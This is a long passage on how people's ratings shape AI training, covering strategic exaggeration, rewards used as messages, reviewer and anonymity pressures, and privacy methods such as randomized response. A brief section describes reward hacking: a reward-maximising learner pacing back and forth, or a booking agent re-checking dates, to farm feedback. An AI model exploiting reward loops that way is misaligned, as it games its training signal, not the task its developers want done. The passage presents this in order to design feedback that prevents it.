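In an invented example of this incentive, five raters say how blunt a model should be on a scale from 1 to 7, and the developer uses the average. Their honest answers are 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, which average 4. The rater who wants a 5 can answer 7 instead and raise the average to 4.4, closer to what they want. If the developer uses the median, the middle answer, it stays at 4 whether that rater says 5 or 7, so that rater gains nothing by exaggerating.

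The proof shows what a determined rater could do but doesn't measure how many raters try. Most annotators may not strongly want to steer a model, and few can tell how their answers will affect it. The risk is greatest when raters know they are training a model and care about the topic, as with politically controversial prompts.

Raters also have to guess how the model learns. In the 2023 experiments, people were told that their choices would train an AI but not how. An AI learning to maximise its own earnings would respond to rejections by making better offers, but one learning to imitate the responder would become pickier about the offers it received. People act on their assumptions about AI. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people present themselves as more analytical when an AI assesses them, because they believe that AI gives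 particular weight to analytical traits.

### Scores as messages to a learner

People may use scores differently when they think they are teaching rather than measuring. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compared two accounts of what a reward means. In the first, a reward is something the learner wants, and the learner repeats whatever earns it. In the second, a reward is a message such as "yes, that was right", and the learner works out from it what the teacher wants.

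The two accounts often predict the same behaviour, but they differ when a task takes several steps. Suppose a dog has to walk four steps along a path to reach the house, and the owner gives it a biscuit for every step in the right direction. A dog that understands the biscuits as messages will learn the route, but one that only wants biscuits can get more of them by repeatedly stepping forward and back.

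Suppose each biscuit is worth 1 point, and each step of delay reduces the value of a later reward or punishment by 10%. Walking straight to the house is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44

If stepping back costs nothing, pacing forever earns a biscuit on every second step:

1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … = 5.26

A learner that maximises reward will therefore never go into the house. The owner could prevent this by taking away a point for every step back, which would reduce the value of pacing to 0.53. But an owner who thinks of biscuits as messages has no reason to do so, because the dog already knows which way is right.

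Ho and colleagues call such a loop a positive reward cycle, and they looked for these cycles in people's feedback. They asked 39 people to train a group of cartoon dogs to reach a house without crossing a garden. Each person watched 24 dogs take one step each and responded using a slider. It ran from a mild shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

Of the 39 people, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one cycle. The researchers also asked each person which combinations of shocks, scoldings, praise and treats a dog would find worthwhile, to check whether a cycle was rewarding by that person's own standards. For one cycle, along the path and back through the garden, the average feedback added up to +1.20 on a scale where the best response to a single step was +1.

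The cycles appeared with both physical and verbal feedback. In a follow-up, 40 people could give only physical feedback, from a shock to a biscuit, and 40 could give only verbal feedback, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. Cycles appeared for 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group. In later experiments, people still showed a strong bias towards using rewards as messages when they taught dogs that improved over time and algorithms that responded to their feedback.

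People didn't all send the same message, though. About 15 of the original 39 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 mostly rewarded a dog for being on an acceptable tile, even if it was walking the wrong way. An algorithm that treated rewards as messages would still misinterpret this second group if it assumed everyone was judging each step.

### Where a reward model misreads the message

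An algorithm designed for messages would treat each score as a clue to what the teacher wants. Before any feedback, it gives every possible goal some probability. It then updates them:

P(goal given the feedback) ∝ P(goal) × P(the feedback if that were the goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner assigns a higher probability to goals that make the teacher's feedback likely, then pursues the most probable goals. The learner gains nothing by getting the same praise twice.

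A standard reward model falls somewhere between the two kinds of learner. It treats raters' answers only as evidence of how good the replies are. If raters choose their answers to teach instead, its scores will be wrong, and training a model to maximise them can magnify the error.

The long reply to the tenant combined sympathy and clear headings with a false legal deadline. A rater who thinks it deserves a 4 might give it a 1 to make sure the model learns never to invent a deadline. The reward model receives the 1 without the reason. If false legal claims mostly appear in long, sympathetic replies, the reward model may learn to penalize sympathy.

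Reward cycles in the strict sense need a sequence of actions, so they are mainly a risk when people score an AI agent step by step. If an agent booking a trip gets a point each time it checks the dates, it may keep checking them. A developer can reduce the risk by giving most of the reward for the completed booking and testing whether any loop gives more reward than finishing the task.

Teaching can also help the learner. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) studied people who demonstrated a task in order to teach it. Standard algorithms for working out someone's goal from their actions learned better from these demonstrations than from ordinary ones, even though the algorithms make no allowance for teaching. A rater who knows that their answers will train a model might similarly look harder for the difference that matters. Whether teaching helps depends on whether the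 algorithm can use what the teacher is trying to convey.

Giving raters a separate place to express disapproval might keep it out of their scores. *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?* reports that people expect a punishment that imposes no loss on the offender to work as well as one that does, provided it communicates disapproval, and that in some situations they prefer it. In the ultimatum game, responders could object only by rejecting the offer. If they could take the $2 and also mark the offer "unfair, do not learn from this", some of the extra rejections might disappear. In AI feedback, a box labelled "The model should never do this" would let a rater condemn the false deadline and still score the rest of the reply honestly.

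### Whether the change is a distortion

Treiman and colleagues describe the extra rejections as a source of bias in AI training. Whether they bias the training depends on what the developer wants to learn.

Suppose a company is building a system to predict which offers its customers will accept. The control group's choices are the better guide because the company wants to predict ordinary behaviour. If the training data came from people who rejected more offers than usual because they were told about AI training, the system would underestimate how many customers accept a low offer.

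If the company wants to know what offers an AI ought to make, it can't learn that from what people accept when a few cents are at stake. Someone may accept $2 and still think that an AI that deals with millions of people should offer $5. If mentioning training leads that person to consider how the AI should behave, the extra rejections may bring the data closer to what the company wants to measure.

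The 2025 paper implies that the rejections are a failure to make optimal decisions. This assumes that the best decision is the one that earns the most money, which many people who reject unfair offers would dispute.

*Students' Evaluations of University Teaching* (Marsh, 1984) counts an influence on ratings as a bias only if it has a substantial causal effect on them and little relation to other indicators of good teaching. Marsh also points out that answers may be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. The ultimatum game experiments show that mentioning training has a causal effect, but they don't include a separate measure of what people think an AI should do, which this test would need to decide whether the effect is a bias.

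In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants read about a decision in an economic game, made by a person or a language model, and say whether each possible choice would be socially appropriate. The instructions define "appropriate" as what most people agree is correct or ethical, but also tell participants to answer from their own opinions, so someone who disagrees with the majority has to decide which instruction to follow.

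A developer could ask raters direct questions and also test whether mentioning training changes their answers. Suppose raters compare the short, correct reply to the tenant with the long, sympathetic one. Some say which they would rather receive, and others say which an AI should give. Within each group, the developer tells a random half that their answers will train a model. The table gives invented percentages of raters who choose the short reply, with two possible results of mentioning training.

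| Question | Training not mentioned | Training mentioned: raters switch questions | Training mentioned: raters feel an extra push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply would you rather receive? | 55% | 69% | 68% |
| Which reply should an AI give? | 70% | 70% | 83% |

In the third column, mentioning training changes only the answers about personal taste, which move to about where the answers to the other question already were. This suggests that raters have stopped reporting their taste and started saying what an AI should do. In the last column, both sets of answers move by 13 points. That includes answers from raters who were already thinking about how an AI should behave, so something else must be affecting them, such as a wish to exaggerate or to look responsible.

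If the first result occurred, a developer could simply ask raters what AI should do, and the training statement would make little difference. To learn people's own tastes, the developer would have to make the question more explicit, for example by adding "Answer for yourself, even if you think an AI should reply differently."

Even if telling raters about training brings out their beliefs about how an AI should behave, only a representative group could claim authority over the model, as Coyne argues. The people who rejected unfair offers largely agreed on what was fair, which was easy to see in a $10 split. But Treiman and colleagues note that people disagree about what is fair in real cases, such as who should receive a donated kidney.

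### What to tell raters

Hiding from raters how their answers will be used is a poor solution. Jawahar and Williams considered whether employers could collect ratings "for research" and then use them to make decisions about staff, and called this a one-time solution at best and dishonest at worst. The same objections apply to misleading annotators, who will eventually learn what their work is for and may then distrust anything they are told later.

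A developer can tell raters truthfully and specifically how their answers will be used. "We will train the model to write replies like the ones you choose" makes clear that a choice affects the whole reply, including its tone and layout, whereas "Your answers will train an AI" leaves raters to guess what the AI will learn. When asking for scores, the developer could add, "Please score the reply as it is. If it contains something the model should never do, tick the box below." This wording hasn't been tested, so a developer should try it on a small group and check for unusually extreme scores.

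The statement should also stay the same throughout a dataset. If half the raters know they are training a model and half think they are taking part in a study, their answers may differ even if they hold the same opinions. If the use changes partway through, the developer can record which statement each rater saw, and which ones they had seen before, so that they can at least look for a difference later.

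## Controlling who sees the answers

A rater who knows what an answer is for may still wonder who will read it. In the deposit example, someone who finds the sympathetic reply tiresome might say so on an anonymous form, but not to the colleague who wrote it. Raters' answers depend on who they think will read them. A form that promises privacy and then asks for an employee number probably won't convince anyone that their answers are private.

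Tourangeau and Yan (2007) concluded in *Sensitive questions in surveys* that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and depends largely on the situation. People edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or repercussions from third parties. Removing the interviewer eliminates only the embarrassment. A rater alone at a screen may worry just as much about repercussions, which can come from anyone who finds the answer later.

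### An interviewer in the room

The errors can be large. The earliest American National Election Studies overstated voter turnout by 10 to 15 percentage points because people said they had voted when they hadn't. Tourangeau and Yan reported that 30% to 70% of clinically confirmed drug users under-report their drug use.

Letting people fill in the form themselves reduces the problem. They report more sexual partners and sexually transmitted infections than they do to an interviewer, although their reports of lifetime drug use don't always change. Nanes and Haim, in *Self-Administered Field Surveys on Sensitive Topics*, found that people were substantially more willing to answer sensitive questions, such as whether they supported the Taliban, when they typed the answers into a tablet instead of telling them to an interviewer. The researchers think people often don't mind revealing an answer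 but don't want anyone to link it to them.

Most raters of AI outputs already work alone at a screen, so this evidence applies mainly to pilot interviews and live workshops, where a researcher watches people judge replies. Even there, the effect should depend on the item, because Tourangeau and Yan found that misreporting depends partly on whether the respondent has anything embarrassing to report. For a rater, that could be a preference for a crude joke over a clean one.

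Survey researchers can check claims about voting against official records and claims about drug use against clinical tests. AI developers have no comparable record of what raters really prefer. If more raters choose the crude joke in private, it is reasonable to guess that the private choice is the honest one, because they have less reason to pretend, but some people also joke or vent when nobody is watching.

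### The person being rated

Students who sign a teaching evaluation know that their instructor could trace a low score to them. In a review of research on the circumstances of student ratings, Feldman (1979) found that students usually gave somewhat higher ratings when they had to identify themselves. They may fear a worse grade or find it harder to be blunt. Anonymous ratings aren't necessarily accurate, though, since anonymity also makes it easier to settle a grudge.

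*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) compares what the same employers said about freelancers in public and in private on an online labour market. Employers on the site hire freelancers for work such as programming and graphic design, then publicly rate them from 1 to 5 stars. In April 2013 the site added a private question: "Would you hire this freelancer again, if you had a similar project?" It told employers that neither the freelancer nor other employers would see the answer.

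| Private answer | Share of employers | Gave 4 or more stars in public | Gave more than 4.75 stars in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 100% | 95.7% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 96% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 69% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 28% | 15.7% |

More than a quarter of the employers who privately said they would definitely not rehire a freelancer still gave that person a public score of at least 4 stars. Employers almost never gave a good private answer and a bad public score.

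Part of the gap could arise because the questions differ. The public score is a weighted average of six qualities, including skills, communication and keeping to a schedule. An employer could honestly rate a freelancer highly on most of these and still not want to hire them again. But this doesn't easily explain why 15.7% of the "definitely not" group gave a perfect or nearly perfect score.

In a survey by the site, 20% of employers said they had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback. Some feared retaliation, while others didn't want to harm the freelancer. The site already revealed both sides' ratings at the same time, so freelancers couldn't give a bad rating in response to one, but an unhappy freelancer could still complain or refuse future work.

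### When private scores become public

By March 2015 employers were giving their private ratings on a numerical scale, and the site began to publish them on freelancers' profiles. To protect employers, it updated each freelancer's average only after five new ratings. A freelancer could therefore work out who gave a particular score only in extreme cases, such as when all five employers gave the lowest one.

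The private scores started to rise as soon as the site began publishing them. Better matches between employers and freelancers could have caused this, so as a check, Filippas and colleagues trained a model on data from before the change to predict the private score from the employer's written comment. After the change, the actual scores rose above the predicted ones. In their preferred analysis, the gap widened by about 0.07 points immediately and then by 0.011 points each month. If that continued, the average would reach the top of the ten-point scale in about seven years.

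The site made the change for everyone at once rather than in a randomised experiment, so something else that happened at the same time could have affected the results. It is still better evidence than comparing stars with private answers, because employers answered the same private question before and after the change.

The researchers describe the choice facing a dissatisfied employer with a simple rule. The employer gives an undeservedly good score if

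b ≤ c × w

where b is what the employer gains from telling the truth, w is what a bad score costs the freelancer, and c is the fraction of that cost that comes back to the employer through guilt or retaliation. Suppose b is 2 and w is 10. An employer with c = 0.1 bears a cost of 1 and tells the truth. An employer with c = 0.3 bears a cost of 3 and inflates the score.

Anonymity lowers c by making retaliation harder, but an anonymous employer can still feel guilty about hurting someone's chances of work. Filippas and colleagues think guilt explains more of the inflation than fear does. They point to research on Airbnb, the home-rental site, where revealing both sides' reviews simultaneously reduced the share of five-star ratings by only 1.5 percentage points. Before March 2015, private scores did not harm the freelancer, so w was zero and even an employer prone to guilt had no reason to inflate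 them.

According to the paper, ratings of products such as films are more spread out than ratings of people and don't drift upwards in the same way, so scores for a model's replies may not inflate much either. But when raters judge example replies that a colleague wrote, a developer would have to hide the raters' names and also either hide who wrote the reply or keep the scores out of decisions about that person.

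Even a public reply to a rating can make people less willing to leave bad ones. Filippas and colleagues cite a study of a travel site where fewer people left bad reviews after hotels started replying to them, although the hotels had not improved. A chatbot that responds to every thumbs-down with a long apology might discourage thumbs-downs in the same way.

Public scores can also drift over the years. The share of freelancers who received five stars rose from 33% to 85%. To test whether raters had become more lenient, the researchers compared the scores given with identical sentences in reviews from 2008 and 2015. These scores were 0.11 stars higher in 2015, about half of the overall rise of 0.21 stars. A developer who collects scores for years could make the same comparison with raters' comments, or include a few old replies in each new batch.

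### An AI that asks about itself

A chatbot that ends a conversation with "How did I do?" is asking people to judge it directly. When a person asks that question about their own performance, others tend to answer more kindly than they would if a third party asked.

Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, tested whether the same is true of computers. In each of two studies, 30 people did a task with a computer and then rated the computer, either on that same machine, on an identical one or on paper. Those who answered on the same machine rated it more favourably, and their ratings varied less from person to person. The computer communicated by text in the first study and by voice in the second.

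In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the text version with 132 people. CASA stands for "Computers Are Social Actors", the theory that people automatically treat computers as they treat other people. A computer presented 20 facts about American culture, tested participants and praised its own teaching as it went through the answers. Participants then rated the computer either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room.

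In the original experiment, which Heyselaar dates to 1994, the ten people who answered on the same computer gave an average rating of 5.6, and the ten who answered on the other one gave 4.5. In the replication, both averages were 5.7. Judging by its test statistic, the original difference was about 1.6 standard deviations. The replication was large enough to rule out a difference close to that size, but not a small one of perhaps a quarter of a standard deviation.

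Heyselaar suggests that people are polite only to technology that is new to them. Heyselaar also raises the possibility that people now expect computers to share data, so they were equally polite on both machines. A paper questionnaire, which the original experiment used, could have helped test this, since people who were being polite to both computers might have been harsher on paper. Heyselaar left it out because people may answer differently on paper for other reasons.

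*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* mentions Heyselaar's result but predicts that people will apply social rules to chatbots, because chatbots are newer than desktop computers and much better at conversation. Neither Nass's team nor Heyselaar tested a chatbot.

People don't seem to be very polite to chatbots. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified users' tone in 250,000 conversations as blunt (terse commands with nothing to soften them) in 81.5% of cases, neutral in 11.6% and polite in 5.6%. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites a finding that people become less polite over the course of a conversation, and that this happens faster with AI than with other people.

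But people who are curt with a chatbot may still rate it leniently. Someone who types "shorter" without a "please" may hesitate to press the thumbs-down button. A developer could easily test this by randomly assigning half of a chatbot's users to answer "How did I do?" inside the conversation and the other half to answer "How did the assistant do?" on a separate page from the developer.

An AI that collects feedback might also make people more candid about themselves. *It's only a computer* (2014) proposed that people would be less afraid to reveal personal things to a virtual interviewer and would try less to make a good impression. Someone might therefore admit to a chatbot that they enjoy crude jokes, but be reluctant to tell it that its own joke wasn't funny. Until someone tests this, it is safer to ask about a model's replies outside the conversation with it. Comparing two replies from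 the same model should also help, since any politeness towards the model would probably benefit both.

### The employer who pays

Paid raters have more reason to worry about the person who checks their work than about a chatbot's feelings. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) tested what happens when people expect someone to check their work but have no money at stake.

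The experiment used a common annotation task. For each of 50 blurred images, 220 people chose one of 16 labels, such as "bear" or "bicycle". They then saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. At the end, a researcher drew one image at random and paid a $5 bonus if the participant's final answer for it was correct.

Everyone also had to join a short video call to learn whether they had earned the bonus. Half the participants read that the researcher would use the call to review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. The instructions didn't say whether switching often was good or bad, and the review had no effect on pay.

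| | No review expected | Review expected |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it disagreed with them | 79% | 6.9 points lower |
| Switched to the AI's answer, out of all images | 44% | 4.5 points lower |
| Final answer correct | 80.9% | 78.2% |
| Uncomfortable about the call | 27 of 110 people | 42 of 110 people |

People who expected a review ignored good advice from the AI and did worse, even though only accuracy could earn them money. Their first answers were about as accurate as the other group's, so the gap arose when they decided whether to switch to the AI's answer. Almog estimates that they chose their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time, over AI answers that were right 85% of the time. This estimate is rough because the AI may have been less accurate than usual on the images where people disagreed with it.

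In an exploratory analysis, AI use fell 9.6 points more among participants who weren't white than among white participants, who showed no response to the review. Only about 84 participants weren't white, so the difference needs replication. If it is real, watching annotators would change some groups' labels more than others', which matters to a developer who has recruited a diverse group to learn what its members think.

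The experiment measured how people use advice, not which of two replies they prefer. But it shows that an observer can change the answers in an annotation task without paying for any particular answer or stating a view. Participants seem to have guessed that the researcher would think less of them for relying on AI. Raters who know someone will review their choices between two replies can make similar guesses, such as that a supervisor will consider the longer reply the more professional choice.

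### When having to justify an answer helps

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on people who expect to justify their judgments to someone else. They found that this expectation leads to careful, self-critical thought mainly when people don't know what the audience thinks and learn, before forming a judgment, that they will have to justify it.

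When people know their audience's view, the easiest way to prepare is to adopt it. A rater who hears that the supervisor likes short replies can pick the short reply about the deposit without checking either reply for errors. A rater who doesn't know the supervisor's view has to prepare for objections to either choice. The supervisor might ask why they chose such a curt reply, or why they didn't notice that the legal deadline in the longer one was false. Thinking about both questions helps the rater find the error.

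It matters when raters learn that a colleague will want an explanation, because people who have already committed to a choice tend to look for reasons why they were right. If raters learn this only after choosing, their explanation is likely to be a defence of the choice. Telling them at the top of the form could change how they read the replies.

In Almog's experiment, people learned about the review before they started and didn't know what the researcher thought of using AI, yet they performed worse. This doesn't refute Lerner and Tetlock, because the review covered how often people took the AI's advice rather than whether they had good reasons for taking it. People could prepare for it more easily by looking independent than by thinking harder. Almog also deliberately chose a task in which extra effort would help little, and on average people were slightly less accurate when they spent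 longer on an image. The experiment could therefore detect harm from being observed but was unlikely to detect a benefit.

Effort helps much more in comparing two long replies than in recognising a blurred bicycle, so accountability might improve the comparisons. But Lerner and Tetlock also found that careful thought can make some errors worse, because people who expect to justify themselves may give weight to irrelevant details. A rater who has to explain a choice might favour the reply with headings, since "it is well organised" is easier to defend than "it felt more honest".

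### Raters whose pay depends on a reviewer

Some annotation projects have a reviewer check a sample of each rater's answers and tie the rater's pay or future work to how often the two agree. This gives the rater a financial reason to predict the reviewer's answer, so the reviewer has far more influence than Almog's researcher had.

Suppose a rater prefers reply A but thinks there is a probability p that the reviewer prefers reply B. If agreement on an item earns a bonus, the expected gain from choosing B instead of A is

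bonus × p − bonus × (1 − p) = bonus × (2p − 1)

With a bonus of 20 cents and p = 0.7, choosing B is worth an extra 8 cents. If the rater has no idea what the reviewer thinks, p is 0.5 and the rater gains nothing by switching. This matches Lerner and Tetlock's first condition, since people can't conform to views they don't know.

But a reviewer's views rarely stay unknown. Raters learn something about what the reviewer likes from every correction, so p moves away from 0.5 as the project goes on. After a few weeks, raters who started out thinking for themselves could become good at imitating the reviewer instead.

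This change would look like an improvement, because quality is usually measured by agreement with the reviewer. Suppose a rater's own preferences match the reviewer's on 70 of 100 items. If the rater learns to give the reviewer's answer on 20 of the other 30, agreement rises to 90%, but the dataset now contains 20 answers that the rater doesn't believe. If the reviewer has an unusual dislike of sympathetic replies, the reward model will learn that dislike from many raters who seem to share it independently.

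When raters apply a written standard, the reviewer should cite the rule behind each correction so that raters learn the rule and not just the reviewer's habits. Paying raters to agree with someone else defeats the purpose if they are meant to report their own taste. The insecure workers whom Munir and colleagues described might find that incentive especially hard to resist.

The size of the effect on AI feedback is unknown, and it could change one answer in a hundred or one in five. Almog studied annotation, but pay didn't depend on the reviewer. Filippas and colleagues studied feedback with real consequences, but for the person being rated. Neither study measured preferences between AI replies. Together with the research on accountability, they make it likely that paying raters to agree with a reviewer shifts their answers towards the reviewer's.

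### Keeping the effort without the pressure

Complete anonymity would remove much of this pressure, but raters might also make less effort. If nobody can trace their answers, they can click the left-hand reply every time and still get paid. The developer also couldn't ask a rater about a strange answer or check whether they would give it again. It is unclear how much less effort people would make. Almog found no significant difference in how long people spent on the images, but even those who expected no review of their AI use still had to face a researcher on a video call.

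A developer doesn't have to choose between full anonymity and full exposure, because different people can see different parts of the data:

- **The person who pays** sees how many items the rater finished and whether they passed checks with a clear right answer, such as "Does either reply state a legal deadline?" This person doesn't see which reply the rater preferred.
- **The reviewer** sees a sample of answers and explanations under a code instead of a name. The reviewer can reject an explanation that describes the wrong reply, but can't cut someone's pay for preferring a reply that the reviewer dislikes.
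- **The analyst** sees all of a rater's answers under the same code, and can look for people who answer implausibly fast or contradict themselves on repeated items.
- **The writer of a reply** sees only results combined from many raters.

This arrangement holds raters responsible for taking care but not for reaching a particular verdict. One weakness is that a reviewer in a team of six may recognise people by their writing style. A rater can also answer the factual checks carefully but rush through the questions of taste. Raters who have lost pay over a disagreement may not believe that their preferences are now safe, even with a clear assurance on the form.

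The form should therefore describe the arrangement in plain words before the first item, for example: "A reviewer may read your explanations without your name. Your pay does not depend on which reply you prefer." If the form only promises that answers are "confidential", raters have to guess whether their supervisor can see them.

A trial could show whether reviewing raters' answers is worthwhile. The developer could randomly tell some raters that a reviewer will see their choices, others that a reviewer will see only their explanations, and the rest that nobody will review individual answers. All three groups would judge some pairs in which one reply contains a definite error and others that differ only in tone. If review helps raters catch errors such as false deadlines but also shifts their choices about tone towards what they think the reviewer likes, the developer should review only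 the factual questions.

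## Hiding or rewarding individual answers

When people distrust a promise of anonymity, survey researchers can seek honest answers in two ways. They can let people obscure each answer so that it reveals little even with a name attached, or pay them in a way that lets them expect to earn the most by answering honestly.

### Randomized response

Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) introduced a way to hide individual answers. Each person got a spinner marked with two groups, A and B, and spun it where the interviewer couldn't see. They then said only whether it pointed to their own group, so the interviewer couldn't tell from a "yes" which group they belonged to.

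Tossing two coins can also hide individual answers. Suppose a developer wants to know how many raters prefer a crude joke to a clean one. Each rater tosses two coins in private. A rater who gets two heads answers "Do you prefer the clean joke?", and everyone else answers "Do you prefer the crude joke?" The developer sees only the "yes" or "no", not which question the rater answered.

Let t be the true share of raters who prefer the crude joke and p the probability of answering the original question, here 0.75. The people who say "yes" are those who prefer the crude joke and got the original question, plus those who prefer the clean joke and got the opposite one:

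observed share = t × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p)

Solving for t gives

t = (observed share + p − 1)/(2p − 1)

If 40% of raters say "yes", the estimated share of raters who prefer the crude joke is (0.40 + 0.75 − 1)/(1.5 − 1) = 0.15/0.5, or 30%. A single "yes" reveals little about the rater who gave it. A supervisor who knew the overall estimate would put the chance that a given rater prefers the crude joke at 30% before hearing the answer, and at 0.30 × 0.75/0.40, or 56%, after hearing a "yes".

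This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With n raters, the variance of the observed share is 0.40 × 0.60/n, or 0.24/n. Dividing by 2p − 1 doubles the chance error, so the variance of the estimate is four times as large, 0.96/n. If everyone answered a direct question honestly, the variance would be 0.30 × 0.70/n, or 0.21/n. The developer therefore needs about 4.6 times as many raters to get the same precision as with honest direct answers. With 1,000 raters, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points instead of 1.4.

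The extra noise is worthwhile only if enough people would lie when asked directly. A fair comparison adds each method's variance to the square of its bias. By that measure, randomized response is more accurate with 1,000 raters once about 9% of the people who prefer the crude joke would hide that preference. With 100 raters, the threshold is about 30%. Both figures assume that everyone answers honestly when using the coins, and Warner left the question of how far people would cooperate to later research.

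### Training on flipped labels

To train a reward model, a developer needs labels for particular pairs of replies, not just a percentage. Labels that raters have flipped at random can still serve, because the developer knows how often raters flip them. If s is the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B, the probability that the record shows A is

p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − s)

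Training then adjusts the scores to make the recorded answers as probable as possible under this formula instead of the usual one. If 70% of raters prefer A, the true score gap is 0.85. With p = 0.75, only 60% of the recorded answers favor A. A developer who ignored the flipping would estimate a gap of 0.41, about half the true size, while the adjusted formula recovers 0.85.

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, analysed this method and found that they could guarantee its accuracy only when flips were rare enough. They therefore designed a second method that works for any p above 0.5. Let LA be the ordinary training penalty when the record shows A, and LB the penalty when it shows B. Apart from a constant factor, their new penalty for a record of A is

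(p × LA − (1 − p) × LB)/(2p − 1)

With p = 0.75, this is 1.5LA − 0.5LB, and a record of B gets 1.5LB − 0.5LA. For a rater who prefers A, the record shows A three quarters of the time, so the average penalty is

0.75 × (1.5LA − 0.5LB) + 0.25 × (1.5LB − 0.5LA) = LA

The flips cancel out on average, but the bound on the error grows by a factor of 1/(2p − 1), which is 2 in this case, so the developer needs about four times as many comparisons to get the same bound. Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data.

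Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a similar correction on language models in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on chosen and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The table shows how often one small model trained on Anthropic's preference data favoured the reply that people had chosen in new pairs.

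| Training method | True answer kept 62% of the time | True answer kept 73% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels, no correction | 58.6% | 60.3% |
| Corrected method | 59.4% | 63.6% |
| No privacy protection | 64.8% | 64.8% |

Most of these figures come from single training runs, and accuracy varied by about a point between runs. The correction's gain in the first column could therefore be chance, but its gain in the second is probably real. Adding noise to the whole training update, a more common way to protect privacy, gave only 55% accuracy, even with a much weaker privacy guarantee. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) also found that randomizing labels balanced privacy and performance better than protecting whole records.

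Jiang and colleagues present their method as an alternative to flipping labels, but its updates are algebraically the same as those from flipping labels and applying the corrected penalty. Their training program does the flipping, so the developer still holds everyone's true answers. This protects raters from outsiders who study the finished model, but it won't reassure a rater who distrusts the developer. To keep their true answers from the developer, raters have to randomly flip their own answers, and the correction works only if they do so at the stated rate.

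Papers on private training usually state the strength of protection as a number, ε. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), for instance, keeps the true label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and flips it otherwise. An ε of 1 gives a 73% chance of keeping the label, and a smaller ε means more flipping.

That guarantee covers one label, but raters often judge hundreds of pairs. If someone prefers the crude joke in all 100 pairs, about 75 of their recorded answers will favour crude jokes, which makes their taste obvious. To reveal no more in 100 answers than one answer reveals at p = 0.75, the rater would have to flip nearly half of them, keeping the true answer about 50.3% of the time. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) shows that randomized response loses much of its accuracy when it has to protect raters who each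 contribute many labels.

Flipping also interferes with quality checks. At p = 0.75, two raters with identical tastes would have matching records only 62.5% of the time, so a developer could easily mistake them for careless workers.

### List experiments

A list experiment hides each rater's answer inside a count. The developer shows a random half of the raters four harmless jokes and asks how many they find funny, but not which ones. The other half see the same four jokes plus the crude one. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, the difference of 0.3 means about 30% of raters find the crude joke funny.

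Raters don't have to toss a coin, but one who reports finding all five jokes funny reveals their answer. The estimate is also noisy: if the counts have a standard deviation of 1 and each half has 500 raters, the standard error is 6.3 percentage points.

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions. The bias from asking directly was typically below 10 percentage points, and about zero in some areas. At the usual sample sizes, list experiments were far less accurate overall than direct questions, even when they removed the bias.

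Blair and colleagues also argue that people distort their answers out of sensitivity only when they have some person or group in mind, think that this audience could find out or infer their answer, think they know which answer it prefers, and expect bad consequences for giving a different one. A developer can check these four conditions before choosing a complicated method. Raters comparing two explanations of photosynthesis probably have no idea which one a supervisor would prefer, so a direct question should be fine.

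### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum doesn't hide anything from the developer. It pays people according to a score that should be highest, on average, when they tell the truth. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, designed it for questions whose answers nobody can check. Each person gives their own answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. The score for an answer is

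ln(share of people who gave the answer/geometric mean of the predicted shares)

The geometric mean of n predictions is the nth root of their product. The score is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted. A separate part of the payment rewards accurate predictions.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Marginal Revolution's *Bayesian lie detectors* (2004) reports Prelec's example of someone who has had more than 20 recent sexual partners. That person will probably assume such behaviour is more common than other people think, even if they lie about their own.

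Suppose raters know that either 30% or 10% of people prefer the crude joke, and think both are equally likely before considering their own taste. Someone who prefers the crude joke is three times as likely to turn up if the true share is 30%, so they give that share a 75% probability and predict that 25% of people prefer the crude joke. By the same reasoning, someone who prefers the clean joke gives the 30% share a 44% probability and predicts that 19% of people prefer the crude joke. If everyone answers honestly, these are the scores.

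| Answer given | Score if 30% prefer the crude joke | Score if 10% do | Expected by someone who prefers the crude joke | Expected by someone who prefers the clean joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | +0.38 | −0.66 | +0.12 | −0.20 |
| Clean | −0.13 | +0.11 | −0.07 | +0.01 |

Both kinds of rater expect to do better by telling the truth, even though those who prefer the crude joke know they are in the minority. Paying raters to match the majority would have encouraged that minority to say they preferred the clean joke.

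The result depends on several assumptions. Honesty is the best strategy only for a rater who believes the others are honest too. If raters expect everyone to claim to like the clean joke, the guarantee no longer holds. Raters must also start with the same beliefs about the population and update them correctly, so that people with the same taste make the same prediction. Finally, the payment must outweigh whatever a rater fears, so a few cents won't be enough for someone who thinks an honest answer could get them fired.

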